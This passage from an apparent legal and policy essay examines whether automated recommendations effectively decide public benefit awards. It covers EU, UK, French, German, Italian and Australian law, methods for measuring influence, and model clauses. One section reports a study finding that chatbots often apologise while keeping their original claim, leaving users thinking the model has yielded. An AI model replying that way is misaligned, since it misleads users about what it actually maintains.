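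Huq argues that if an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system as well as the case, including whether the system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is. The more the authority relies on the system's output, the further it should inquire. He thinks this is necessary because the safeguards that replaced Article 22 in the UK in February 2026 don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

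Suppose the home-care agency has tested its system only on people over 65, and the claimant is 30. An official who follows the figure of 28 without knowing this has a poor basis for the award, even after spending a long time on the file. An official can't test the software while handling a claim, but the agency could test it once and tell its staff where it is weak.

The duty is not very demanding, though. The authority mainly decides for itself how much to inquire, and courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. A claimant who shows only that another round of testing would have been sensible will lose. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about the system may become so central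 that a decision made without it is irrational. Vague rules, such as "hours sufficient to meet the claimant's needs", help the claimant, because courts expect an authority with wide discretion to know more before using it.

### A letter that decided nothing

Dictation and *Tameside* both concern how an official made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether an official had made a decision at all.

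Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1,157,000, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 the office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a figure it described as "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, he borrowed money and paid on time. But a tax officer had produced the letter by typing details into a computer template and had not read it before it went out. The officer had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. In 2016 the office waived only a very small part of the interest.

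All three judges thought that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two of them found for the tax office. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The officer had sent the letter, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, so he had not decided to waive it. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

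The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the majority's idea of a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", because agencies already used software to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff had privately thought.

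The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, and his doubt looks better founded as agencies let software write more of their letters. Suppose the home-care agency's software mistakenly sends the claimant a letter granting 40 hours, and she hires a carer. On the majority's approach, the agency could later cut her hours to 28 by showing that no official had concluded that she should have 40.

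### One award under four tests

The table gives the likely answers for the award of 28 hours, assuming that the regulation leaves the number to an official's judgement and that no statute lets the system decide.

| How the agency arrives at 28 | Automated decision under Article 22? | Unlawful dictation? | How much must the agency know about the system? | A decision at all, on the *Pintarich* majority's test? |
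|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official records a figure before seeing the system's | Probably not | No | Less, because the official relies on it less | Yes |
| The official sees 28 first and has four minutes for the file | Probably | Probably, if managers expect officials to accept it | A lot | Yes |
| 28 takes effect because no official objected in time | Yes | Yes, in effect | A lot | Probably not |
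| The system fixes 28 and locks the record | Yes | Yes, in effect | A lot | Probably not |

The second row describes Office B, where officials need a manager's approval to change a figure. An official there who glances at 28 and signs has reached a conclusion and acted on it. The *Pintarich* majority required only that, and did not judge how well anyone had thought. Under Article 22, which belongs to a different legal system, the same glance may be a token review, and the decision would then count as automated.

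In the last two rows, the absence of a human gives the claimant protection under Article 22, but on the *Pintarich* test it may mean that there is no decision for her to rely on. The majority left room to avoid that result by accepting that their test may not suit every issue. A legislature can also prevent it by providing that a program's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia has done for the registration of business names. Kerr's test would avoid it too, since anyone who got the letter would think that the agency had decided.

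The answers also depend on the regulation. If it set the hours in a table, the rule against dictation would no longer apply in any of the four rows. Article 22 would still apply to an automated award, because it doesn't depend on whether the rules leave anyone a choice.

The tests also differ in what the claimant can win. If the agency breaches Article 22, it must either put a person in charge for every claimant or find a law that authorises the automation. If the claimant wins on dictation or the duty to inquire, the court will usually send her award back for a fresh decision. An official who then reads the whole file and looks into the system's record may still lawfully award 28 hours.

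## How to measure whether a recommendation settles the outcome

An agency that wants to show that its officials make the decisions can report how often they reject the system's recommendations. This override rate is easy to calculate from case records, but it can't show whether the system changed anyone's decision.

### One override rate, two different systems

Suppose a system recommends refusing 300 home-care claims and officials refuse 285 of them, an override rate of 5 per cent. The low rate could mean that officials rubber-stamp the recommendations, or that the recommendations are good and officials agree with them. To tell which, we need to know how many of the 300 claims the officials would have refused if they hadn't seen the recommendation.

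That number gives the system's influence, which is how much the chance of an outcome changes because officials saw the recommendation, with the case held fixed:

influence = share refused with the recommendation shown − share refused with it hidden

If the officials would have refused 280 claims anyway, the influence is 95 − 93.3, or less than 2 percentage points, and the system has added about five refusals. If they would have refused only 150, the influence is 95 − 50 = 45 points, and 135 more people go without care because of the recommendation. The "draws strongly" test from the *SCHUFA* ruling can't easily distinguish these cases. The test was based on how often banks refuse people with low scores, and the officials follow the system equally often in both cases.

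A high override rate can also make officials look more independent than they are. Suppose they refuse 180 of the 300 claims the system recommended refusing, an override rate of 40 per cent. If they would have refused only 30 on their own, the system's recommendations raised the refusal rate by 50 percentage points.

The formula gives a net figure, so five extra refusals could mean that five claims changed from approval to refusal. They could also mean that 20 did, while 15 changed from refusal to approval because some officials distrust the software.

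### How to find the missing number

The most reliable method is to hide the recommendation at random. The system processes every claim and stores its result, but the official sees the results for only a random selection of claims. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. Claims with and without a visible recommendation will be alike on average, so a clear difference in their refusal rates must come from the recommendation.

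The agency needs enough claims for this to work. With 300 in each group, the difference between 95 and 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the agency could be confident that the influence is large. The difference between 95 and 93.3 per cent has a margin of about 4 points, which is too wide to distinguish a small influence from none.

Claimants may object to taking part in an experiment, although those in the hidden group have their claims decided the way all claims were before the agency bought the system. If the agency can't hide recommendations on live claims, it can ask other officials to judge a sample of finished files without seeing the recommendations. This is less realistic, because these officials know their answers won't affect the claims and they can't visit the claimant. The agency also has to remove every trace of the recommendation from each file, including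 notes the first official wrote after seeing it. It should compare overall refusal rates instead of counting disagreements, because two officials may disagree about a file even when neither has seen a recommendation.

Hiding recommendations claim by claim can also give the wrong answer if officials learn from the system. After a year, they may refuse the kinds of claim that it usually recommends refusing, even when the screen is blank. Wang and Baiocchi therefore separate the effect of seeing a first recommendation from the effect of getting used to them. They define these effects for the people whom decisions affect, but the same subtractions work for refusal rates. In the example, the rates might look like this:

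| What the officials have seen | Share of claims refused |
|---|---|
| No recommendations, ever | 50% |
| Their first recommendation, today | 70% |
| Recommendations for a year, including today | 95% |
| Recommendations for a year, but not today | 90% |

The full influence is 45 points, of which 20 appear immediately and 25 develop as officials get used to the system. An agency that began hiding recommendations in the second year would compare 95 per cent with 90 per cent and report an influence of about 5 points. It would miss the other 40 because its officials would by then apply the system's standards without help.

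Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation. They recommend randomising officials instead of claims, so that some always see recommendations, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered dates. The method assumes that what one official sees doesn't affect another's decisions, which is hard to guarantee when they share an office.

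### What happened when researchers hid the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers hid a risk score from a judge in about half of cases. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the PSA for everyone but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even.

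Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year and found little overall effect. The judge released people on a signature in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the data. The judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often when the printout was available (standard error 2.0). Splitting the figures by recommendation shows why the totals barely moved.

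| What the PSA recommended | Cash bail, PSA hidden | Cash bail, PSA shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | +8 points |
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) | −3 points |

The PSA seems to have made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The first effect could be as small as about 1 point or as large as about 16, and the second could be due to chance. But the judge declined to impose cash bail in nearly half of the cases in which the printout recommended it, so the PSA wasn't settling the outcome.

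Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the judge's misclassification rate was the same with and without the PSA, and that results would have been worse if the score or a language model had replaced the judge. The language model is at least two years old, and the trial covered only one judge, who may not be typical. But Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

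A tool can also improve decisions without pushing them towards its own predictions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial covering 4,681 cases, in which child protection teams decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

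Teams that could see the score investigated no more families than teams that couldn't, and no more of the children with high scores. Yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among children in that group. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew the teams' attention to facts it didn't include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse on its own. An agency that only checked whether high scores led to more investigations would have concluded that the tool had no influence, although it apparently kept some children out of hospital.

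*How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high or very low ones. A tool could therefore have little influence on average even if it settled most of the extreme cases.

There is less evidence on officials who use language models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on access to food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate. Influence is also harder to measure when an official talks with a chatbot, because nobody can record what it would have recommended in a conversation that never took place. An agency can still randomise which officials have access to the chatbot.

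### Time per file and deliberate errors

Timing officials can help show how they reached their decisions, which measuring the recommendation's influence doesn't. If they spend 20 minutes on a claim when the recommendation is hidden and four when they can see it, the system has probably replaced most of their reading. That may be harmless if it only saves them from searching through old records, but nobody can study an 80-page file in four minutes. Spending the same four minutes on every claim is also a bad sign, because complicated claims should take longer.

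A more direct test is to give officials some recommendations that the agency knows are wrong. Suppose it prepares 40 fictional files in which the claimant plainly qualifies for care. Officials who see no recommendation wrongly refuse four of them (10%), while those who see a recommendation to refuse turn down 28 (70%). The wrong recommendation has an influence of 60 percentage points. Officials who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the agency should mix the fictional files in with ordinary work.

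Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran a similar test in the Netherlands in the early 2020s. They showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The two groups followed it about equally, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, by which they meant extra deference to software. This result doesn't rule out deference to the algorithm, since people can defer too much to experts as well.

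A second experiment found the same, but participants were also more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made little difference whether the prediction came from software or an expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful. An agency that tests its own staff should therefore vary the claimants' backgrounds in the fictional files, since officials may catch errors for some groups and miss them for others.

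### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with access to different kinds of help. The system only gave advice, and staff could change its result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 per cent of cases. In a later count, the figure was below 4 per cent.

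Staff didn't necessarily agree with the system. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They also had to justify changing a result but not accepting one, as in Office B.

Some caseworkers got round the system by adjusting the answers they entered to get the result they wanted. Official statistics would count such a case as agreement, although the caseworker had made the decision. The low override rate therefore can't show how often the system, rather than a caseworker, decided the outcome.

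Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer's recommendation settled the outcome, but in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shaped how staff oversaw the system. A national override rate would hide these differences, so an agency needs to measure the system's influence in each office.

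In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do the checking the policies expect. The Polish experience fits this conclusion, but the later child protection trial is an exception. Its teams discussed each family together and had information the algorithm lacked. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system, and a trial with hidden recommendations and deliberate errors would provide that evidence.

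### Advice given directly to the person affected

A claimant who gets 28 hours may ask a chatbot whether to appeal. The advice goes directly to her rather than through an official, so the question is how far she follows it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, cites preliminary evidence that ChatGPT's advice can influence people as much as a human expert's. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they tested weaker models than people use now.

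How often people follow advice is as poor a measure here as the override rate is for officials. Villiger notes that about 75 per cent of what people watch on Netflix apparently comes from its personalised recommendations, but many of those viewers might have picked the same film anyway. Recommendations can also change what people like, because repeated exposure to a type of film tends to make them enjoy it more. After a year, the system's predictions may match a viewer's taste partly because the system shaped it. Similarly, some officials apply a system's standards even when it shows them no recommendation.

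To measure a chatbot's persuasive power, researchers could randomly vary what it recommends. Suppose it advises 100 claimants with similar cases to appeal and another 100 to accept the award. If 80 in the first group appeal and 30 in the second, the difference in advice has changed the appeal rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers should use invented cases, since bad advice could lead a real claimant to lose her care.

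A chatbot's influence also depends on how it responds when the user objects. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,310 scripted conversations. In each one, a user asked a question, got an answer and then challenged it, for example by writing "You're not qualified to advise on this." Another language model classified the 32,340 replies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

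The models apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise took their side in 85 per cent of replies, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. They kept it in 59 per cent of the replies with an explicit apology. A user who reads "I'm sorry, you're right to question that" may therefore think the model has backed down when it has not.

The models also differed a great deal. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may already be out of date. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because the scripted challenges gave the models little reason to change a correct answer. But a claimant can't find out whether advice is sound just by objecting to it, because one model may repeat a mistake and another may give up a correct answer.

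Models referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57 per cent of replies that gave health advice, compared with 6 per cent of replies to factual questions. Good human advisers often make such referrals too. A referral helps less if the user can't get an appointment for three months, because she may act on the chatbot's answer in the meantime.

### When influence amounts to authority

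Strong influence alone doesn't show that a system has de facto authority, since officials may change their decisions because the system pointed out something they missed. Deliberate errors can help distinguish authority from useful advice. Suppose two offices each show an influence of 45 points on ordinary claims, and both judge the 40 fictional files in which the claimant plainly qualifies.

| | Office C | Office D |
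|---|---|---|
| Influence on ordinary claims | 45 points | 45 points |
| Wrong refusals, recommendation hidden | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Wrong refusals, recommendation to refuse shown | 6 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Influence of a wrong recommendation | 5 points | 60 points |

Officials in Office C follow the system's recommendations when the file supports them and usually reject them when it doesn't, so they are taking good advice. Officials in Office D approve most of the refusals the system recommends, even when the file plainly contradicts them. The system there largely settles the outcome, even if the agency calls its recommendations advice.

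That doesn't prove that Office D makes worse decisions overall. An official who can't tell which recommendations are wrong may do best to accept all of them, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. But the system has de facto authority even if officials have good reason to defer to it, and the agency should then justify using it as a decision-maker instead of describing it as an adviser.

No particular number of points marks the boundary, so a legislature that wants a threshold will have to choose one. It should also say whether the threshold applies to all claims together or to each type of recommendation. In Dane County, a single figure for all cases would have hidden most of the PSA's influence.

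A similar test works for a claimant who asks a chatbot whether to appeal. If she would follow its advice either way, the chatbot settles her choice in practice, although she remains free to ignore it. That may be sensible if the chatbot has information about the rules on appeals that she lacks. It is harder to defend if she is deciding whether to move into a care home. Villiger argues that some experiences change people so much that nobody can know beforehand how a person will value them, and that even an ideal AI system would lack the data to predict it. If moving into a care home is such an experience, a chatbot can't predict whether she will be glad she moved, even if it has accurate data on fees and staffing levels.

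## How to write a bar, and what existing laws have chosen

A legislature that wants people to decide home-care awards has to write a rule that courts can apply and agencies can't easily avoid. Small differences in wording can determine whether an agency may lawfully let a program set the claimant's 28 hours. Legislators have written such rules since the 1970s, and the rules differ considerably.

### Which decisions to cover

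In 1974 a French government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number caused an outcry. Four years later, parliament passed a data protection law. Its second article covered decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Public bodies and companies could use that processing, but not as the only basis for the decision.

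This scope would suit a legislature that accepts the argument from blame. A finding that a claimant lied about her condition assesses her behaviour, so the French rule would have covered it. An award of 28 hours is based on her needs, so the agency could have automated it.

The EU's 1995 data protection directive took up the French idea and widened it. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them, for example on their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR later replaced the directive. Its Article 22 doesn't require the processing to evaluate anyone, so it also covers decisions made by a program that only adds up ticked boxes.

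Italy listed fields of activity instead. Law 132 of 2025 keeps AI in a supporting role in public administration, the courts and medicine, with a separate article for each. An official can apply such a list more easily than a test of "significant" effects, but the list leaves out any field its drafters didn't think of. The law also uses the AI Act's definition of AI, so an agency could probably avoid the law by replacing its model with a table of hours. A bar on "automated processing" would still cover the table.

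A bar can also describe the decision too narrowly. Arkansas's Resource Utilization Groups system sorted people into groups, each with its own number of hours. If a law reserved only "the number of hours" for officials, an agency could let software choose the group and have an official read the number off a list. The bar should cover any step that determines the hours in practice.

### All outcomes, or only bad ones

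Few claimants object when software gives them everything they asked for. The 1995 directive reflected this by letting a company automate a contract decision without further safeguards if it granted the person's request.

The best argument for a bar that covers only bad outcomes is that it gives officials more time for the people who need it. Suppose officials have four minutes for each of 1,000 claims. If software approves 700 of them in full, the officials can spend more than 13 minutes on each of the other 300.

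But the officials will know that the system approved none of those 300 files, so sending them a file amounts to recommending a refusal, even if the screen shows no recommendation. The agency could reduce this effect by mixing in 100 claims that the system would have approved. Officials would then have ten minutes per file and couldn't assume that each claim was weak.

The drafter must also define a bad outcome. Suppose a claimant who now gets 34 hours a week asks for 40, and the system calculates 36. That is four hours fewer than she requested but two more than she gets now. If the law compares the result with the request, any claimant can guarantee a human decision by asking for all 168 hours in the week. If it compares the result with the current award, first-time applicants get no protection.

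### How much reliance is too much

In 1992 the European Commission defended its draft of the directive's rule by warning that a machine's result can look so objective that people give it too much weight. But the rule applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it didn't cover someone who gave the machine's result far too much weight while also giving a little to the file.

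France's rule for courts, still in force in slightly different words, never had this gap because it leaves out the word "solely". A French judge assessing a defendant's conduct probably couldn't base any part of the decision on a COMPAS score, whereas judges in Wisconsin may consider one if it doesn't determine the sentence. The French rule is easier to enforce, since a court only has to ask whether the score was part of the basis for the decision. But it also gives up any good the advice might do. In the child protection trial, injuries fell when teams could see a score, and a bar this strict would have ended that benefit.

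California's rule falls between these two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after he vetoed a similar bill. The law takes effect in July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If they rely on one *primarily*, a person must review its output along with other evidence, such as performance reviews, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) explains.

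If a law bars sole reliance on an AI system, an employer might try to comply by having a manager sign the decision. Under SB 947 the signature isn't enough, because the employer would still be relying primarily on the system. The manager would have to look for other evidence, which may not be independent of the system. If the same software scored the worker's calls all year and a supervisor copied the scores into a performance review, the review only repeats them.

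It is also harder to prove that an official relied "primarily" on a system than that he relied "solely" on it. An agency can measure its system's average influence on officials, but that doesn't show how much it influenced one claimant's award. She can't find out what the official would have awarded without seeing the system's figure. A bar on primary reliance therefore works better as a duty on the agency, which an inspector can test across hundreds of files, than as a right that each claimant can enforce only by proving a violation in her own case.

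### Who has to decide

A law can require that the decision be made by a human being of any kind, a trained official or a member of a particular profession. Italy's Law 132 varies the requirement by field. In medicine, the decision always rests with medical professionals. In the courts, the judge must interpret and apply the law, assess the facts and evidence, and make the ruling. In public administration, a person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result.

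Requiring a professional makes it more likely that whoever decides can spot a mistake. It also costs more, and claimants wait longer if there are too few nurses. Requiring only "a person" avoids both problems, but an agency could then give the job to a temporary clerk who has never met anyone who needs home care.

Making the official solely responsible risks blaming the person with the least power to prevent a bad award. An Italian-style rule would do this in Office B, where changing the figure requires a two-page form and a manager's approval. The Italian law requires public bodies to train staff, but it also requires them to manage with the people and money they already have.

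The EU's AI Act requires human *oversight* of high-risk systems, which is less than a human decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems with which public authorities judge who qualifies for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it
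- disregard or reverse an output
- stop the system

Whoever uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires an official to decide each award. An agency could probably comply by having a few trained supervisors monitor thousands of automatic awards, as long as they could actually intervene. Supervisors who see many awards together may notice that everyone with a certain condition is losing hours, which an official with one file can't see. But they could easily miss one claimant with an unusual case.

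The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. It was due in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act delayed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as public benefits. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendment as a way to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, adopted the amendment on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

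### What to let through

Almost every bar has exceptions, and a wide enough exception can reverse it. Since 2017, Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only if a legal provision permits the automation and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

This comes close to the distinction between choices that have a correct answer and those that don't, but the condition protects less than it seems to. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague word such as "sufficient" requires. An official applying the word then has no legal margin, so the condition doesn't stop the decision from being automated. The rule also gives a government that wants to automate a reason to abolish discretion. It could replace "hours sufficient to meet the claimant's needs" with a table and then automate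 lawfully, and no official could help a claimant whose needs didn't fit the table.

Germany has a looser rule for social security. An agency may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it must take account of important facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. If a claimant writes that her daughter has moved abroad, for example, an official or the software has to pick that up. The rule uses officials' time well if the agency can recognise the cases that need an official, but it may be using the software to sort them.

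France added an exception for public bodies in 2018, when it adapted its law to the GDPR. They may now base individual decisions solely on an algorithm if they tell the person so and can explain, in detail and in plain terms, how it handled the case. They may not use an algorithm this way on sensitive data such as health records, or let one decide an administrative appeal alone. A claimant in France can therefore get one human decision by appealing, whereas Sparks and Jayaram would automate appeals too.

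The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, accepted the exception on the understanding that agencies would not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval. A language model doesn't usually revise itself while in use, so it might pass that test. The duty to explain would be harder to meet, since few agencies could say in detail how a model had arrived at 28.

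Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection law have let organisations automate most significant decisions without showing that a contract, a statute or the person's consent permits it. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could decide whether a ten-second review is enough.

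The argument for the UK's approach is that most automated decisions are probably correct and few people contest them, so safeguards after the decision cost less than having a human make every one. The approach works best for people who can complain and can manage while they wait, and a claimant who can't get out of bed may not be able to do either.

However, Parliament kept a stricter rule for sensitive data, and a home-care file contains a lot of it. The table shows how each country's own rules would treat the claimant's award. In France, Germany and Italy, the agency would also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

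| Rules | Could software alone set the claimant's hours? |
|---|---|
| France | Not under the exception for public bodies, because the file contains health data |
| Germany, social security | Yes, unless something in the case calls for an official |
| Italy | No, if the software counts as AI. A program that applies a table may fall outside the law |
| UK | Only with her explicit consent, or if the law requires or authorises it for reasons of substantial public interest |

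So the country that did most to relax its general rule may still protect this claimant better than Germany does.

### Permission or prohibition

The EU is debating whether to rewrite Article 22 as a permission. In November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under the existing exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

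"You may only if" and "you may not unless" are logically equivalent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, still objected to the change. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), adopted in February, they argued that people might read the permitted cases too broadly. They proposed that a decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies, and wanted the law to confirm that individuals could still invoke the rule as a right. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also complained that the Commission was turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

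The wording matters most when a case is unclear. A court that starts from a prohibition will tend to read an exception narrowly and expect the agency to justify using it. But the CJEU has already read a "right" as a prohibition, so it might have read a "permission" the same way.

The Commission's change to the exception for contracts would probably make more practical difference. At present, a company may automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract, and one could argue that it never is when a person could decide instead. Under the Commission's text, it wouldn't matter whether a person could. The EDPB and EDPS agree that this possibility shouldn't rule out automation, but they disagree with the Commission about which alternatives the company must consider. The Commission would require it to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods. The EDPB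 and EDPS would include methods that aren't automated, so a company whose staff could do the job equally well, with less intrusion, would have to use its staff.

This would matter to Uber, which has contracts with its drivers, but would matter little to the home-care agency, which would need a law authorising the automation under either version.

Governments in the Council largely sided with the regulators in the drafts they discussed last spring. An April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that kept the prohibition, with limited exemptions, at several governments' request. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), went back to a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the Council's text was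 practically the same as today's Article 22 and so failed to make fully automated decisions fit for the future.

The Council had expected to agree its position in June, but eight governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, from the Czech trade association AAVIT. On 7 October ambassadors failed to agree, but on 21 October they settled the Council's negotiating mandate, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Talks can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, and in late October it had none. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The joint draft from its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).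 Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### Who enforces the bar

A fine can hurt a company such as Uber, but one on a home-care agency may come out of its care budget. Under the GDPR, each EU country chooses whether its regulator can fine public bodies. The regulator can still order the agency to stop, which is usually more useful to claimants than a fine.

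Alternatively, the law can void the decision. Since July 2020, a French public body that relies solely on an algorithm has had to state this in the decision, or the decision is void. This gives agencies a strong reason to be open. But it could also harm the person it protects, because a claimant whose award of 28 hours is void may have no hours until someone makes a new award. A drafter can prevent this by voiding the award only where that helps the claimant, or by continuing her old award in the meantime.

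Claimants also need a way to find out, and prove, that software made the decision. The agency has records of how long an official had the file open and whether anyone changed the figure, so the agency should have to prove that a person decided. It would then keep more records, some only to defend itself, and officials would have less time for files. The extra work seems justified, since otherwise the claimant has to prove something that only the agency can see.

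The law should also let organisations complain on claimants' behalf. The Uber case began with such a complaint, and people who need help to get dressed are less likely than drivers to bring a case themselves.

### Two clauses for home care

A legislature could write the bar around the official's decision:

> **Clause A.** An official must decide how many hours of home care a claimant receives. If the number is lower than the claimant asked for or now receives, the official must first speak to the claimant, and must give written reasons for the number. If the agency breaks this rule, the claimant may rely on the award but the agency may not rely on it against her.

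The last sentence prevents a result like the one in *Pintarich*. If software mistakenly grants a claimant 40 hours, the claimant can hold the agency to that grant.

The agency could get round clause A through its application form. Suppose a new claimant enters her needs on the agency's website, which calculates 28 hours and displays a button labelled "Request 28 hours". If she presses it and is given 28 hours, she has received what she asked for, so nobody has to speak to her or give reasons. An official still has to make the decision, but has little reason to look further. The legislature could close this gap by requiring the agency to record what the claimant wants before showing her any figure.

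An official could also make a 30-second phone call and then ask a language model to write reasons for the system's figure. Even excellent reasons would not show how the official had reached the number. Or the agency could delay making an award. Clause A governs awards, so a new claimant who never receives one has nothing to challenge. The clause needs a deadline, after which the claimant gets a provisional number of hours until an official decides.

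Another approach is to regulate how strongly the system influences officials:

> **Clause B.** The agency may show its officials a suggested number of hours, or anything that reveals one, only if an independent body has tested those officials in the past year. In that test, showing wrong suggestions must not have raised the share of wrong decisions by more than 15 percentage points.

This is the test with deliberate errors. Office C, where the effect was 5 points, would pass, but Office D would have to hide its system's figures. The limit of 15 points is a political choice. With 40 test decisions in each group, Office C's result has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true effect could be above the limit. With 400, the margin falls below 5 points.

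An agency could pass by making the errors obvious. Any official will reject a suggestion of two hours a week for someone who can't get out of bed, but may accept 28 for someone who needs 36. The independent body should therefore choose both the errors and the offices, because the agency would otherwise offer its best office. The agency might also replace the number with a label such as "moderate need". Officials who know that "moderate" usually means about 28 hours can still infer the number, though the agency will deny that they can.

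Officials who have used the system for years may repeat its mistakes even when they can't see its figure. Both groups in the test would then make many wrong decisions, so the difference between them would be small and the agency would pass. To prevent this, the legislature could also limit the total share of wrong decisions, or require a comparison with officials who have never used the system.

Clause B restricts only what the agency shows the officials, so the simplest way for an agency to avoid it is to let the system issue awards by itself. There would then be no officials to test. A legislature that adopted clause B would need clause A as well.

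## What makes a human decision more than a signature

An agency can obey a rule that officials must decide every award and still leave the decisions to its software, if it gives the officials too little time, information or freedom to do anything but sign. A law that requires human decisions therefore needs a standard for how agencies organise those decisions.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority published such a standard in July 2025, a year before it fined Uber. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance consists mainly of examples and questions under four headings:

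- **People:** can the official consider everything relevant, and are they competent to judge it?
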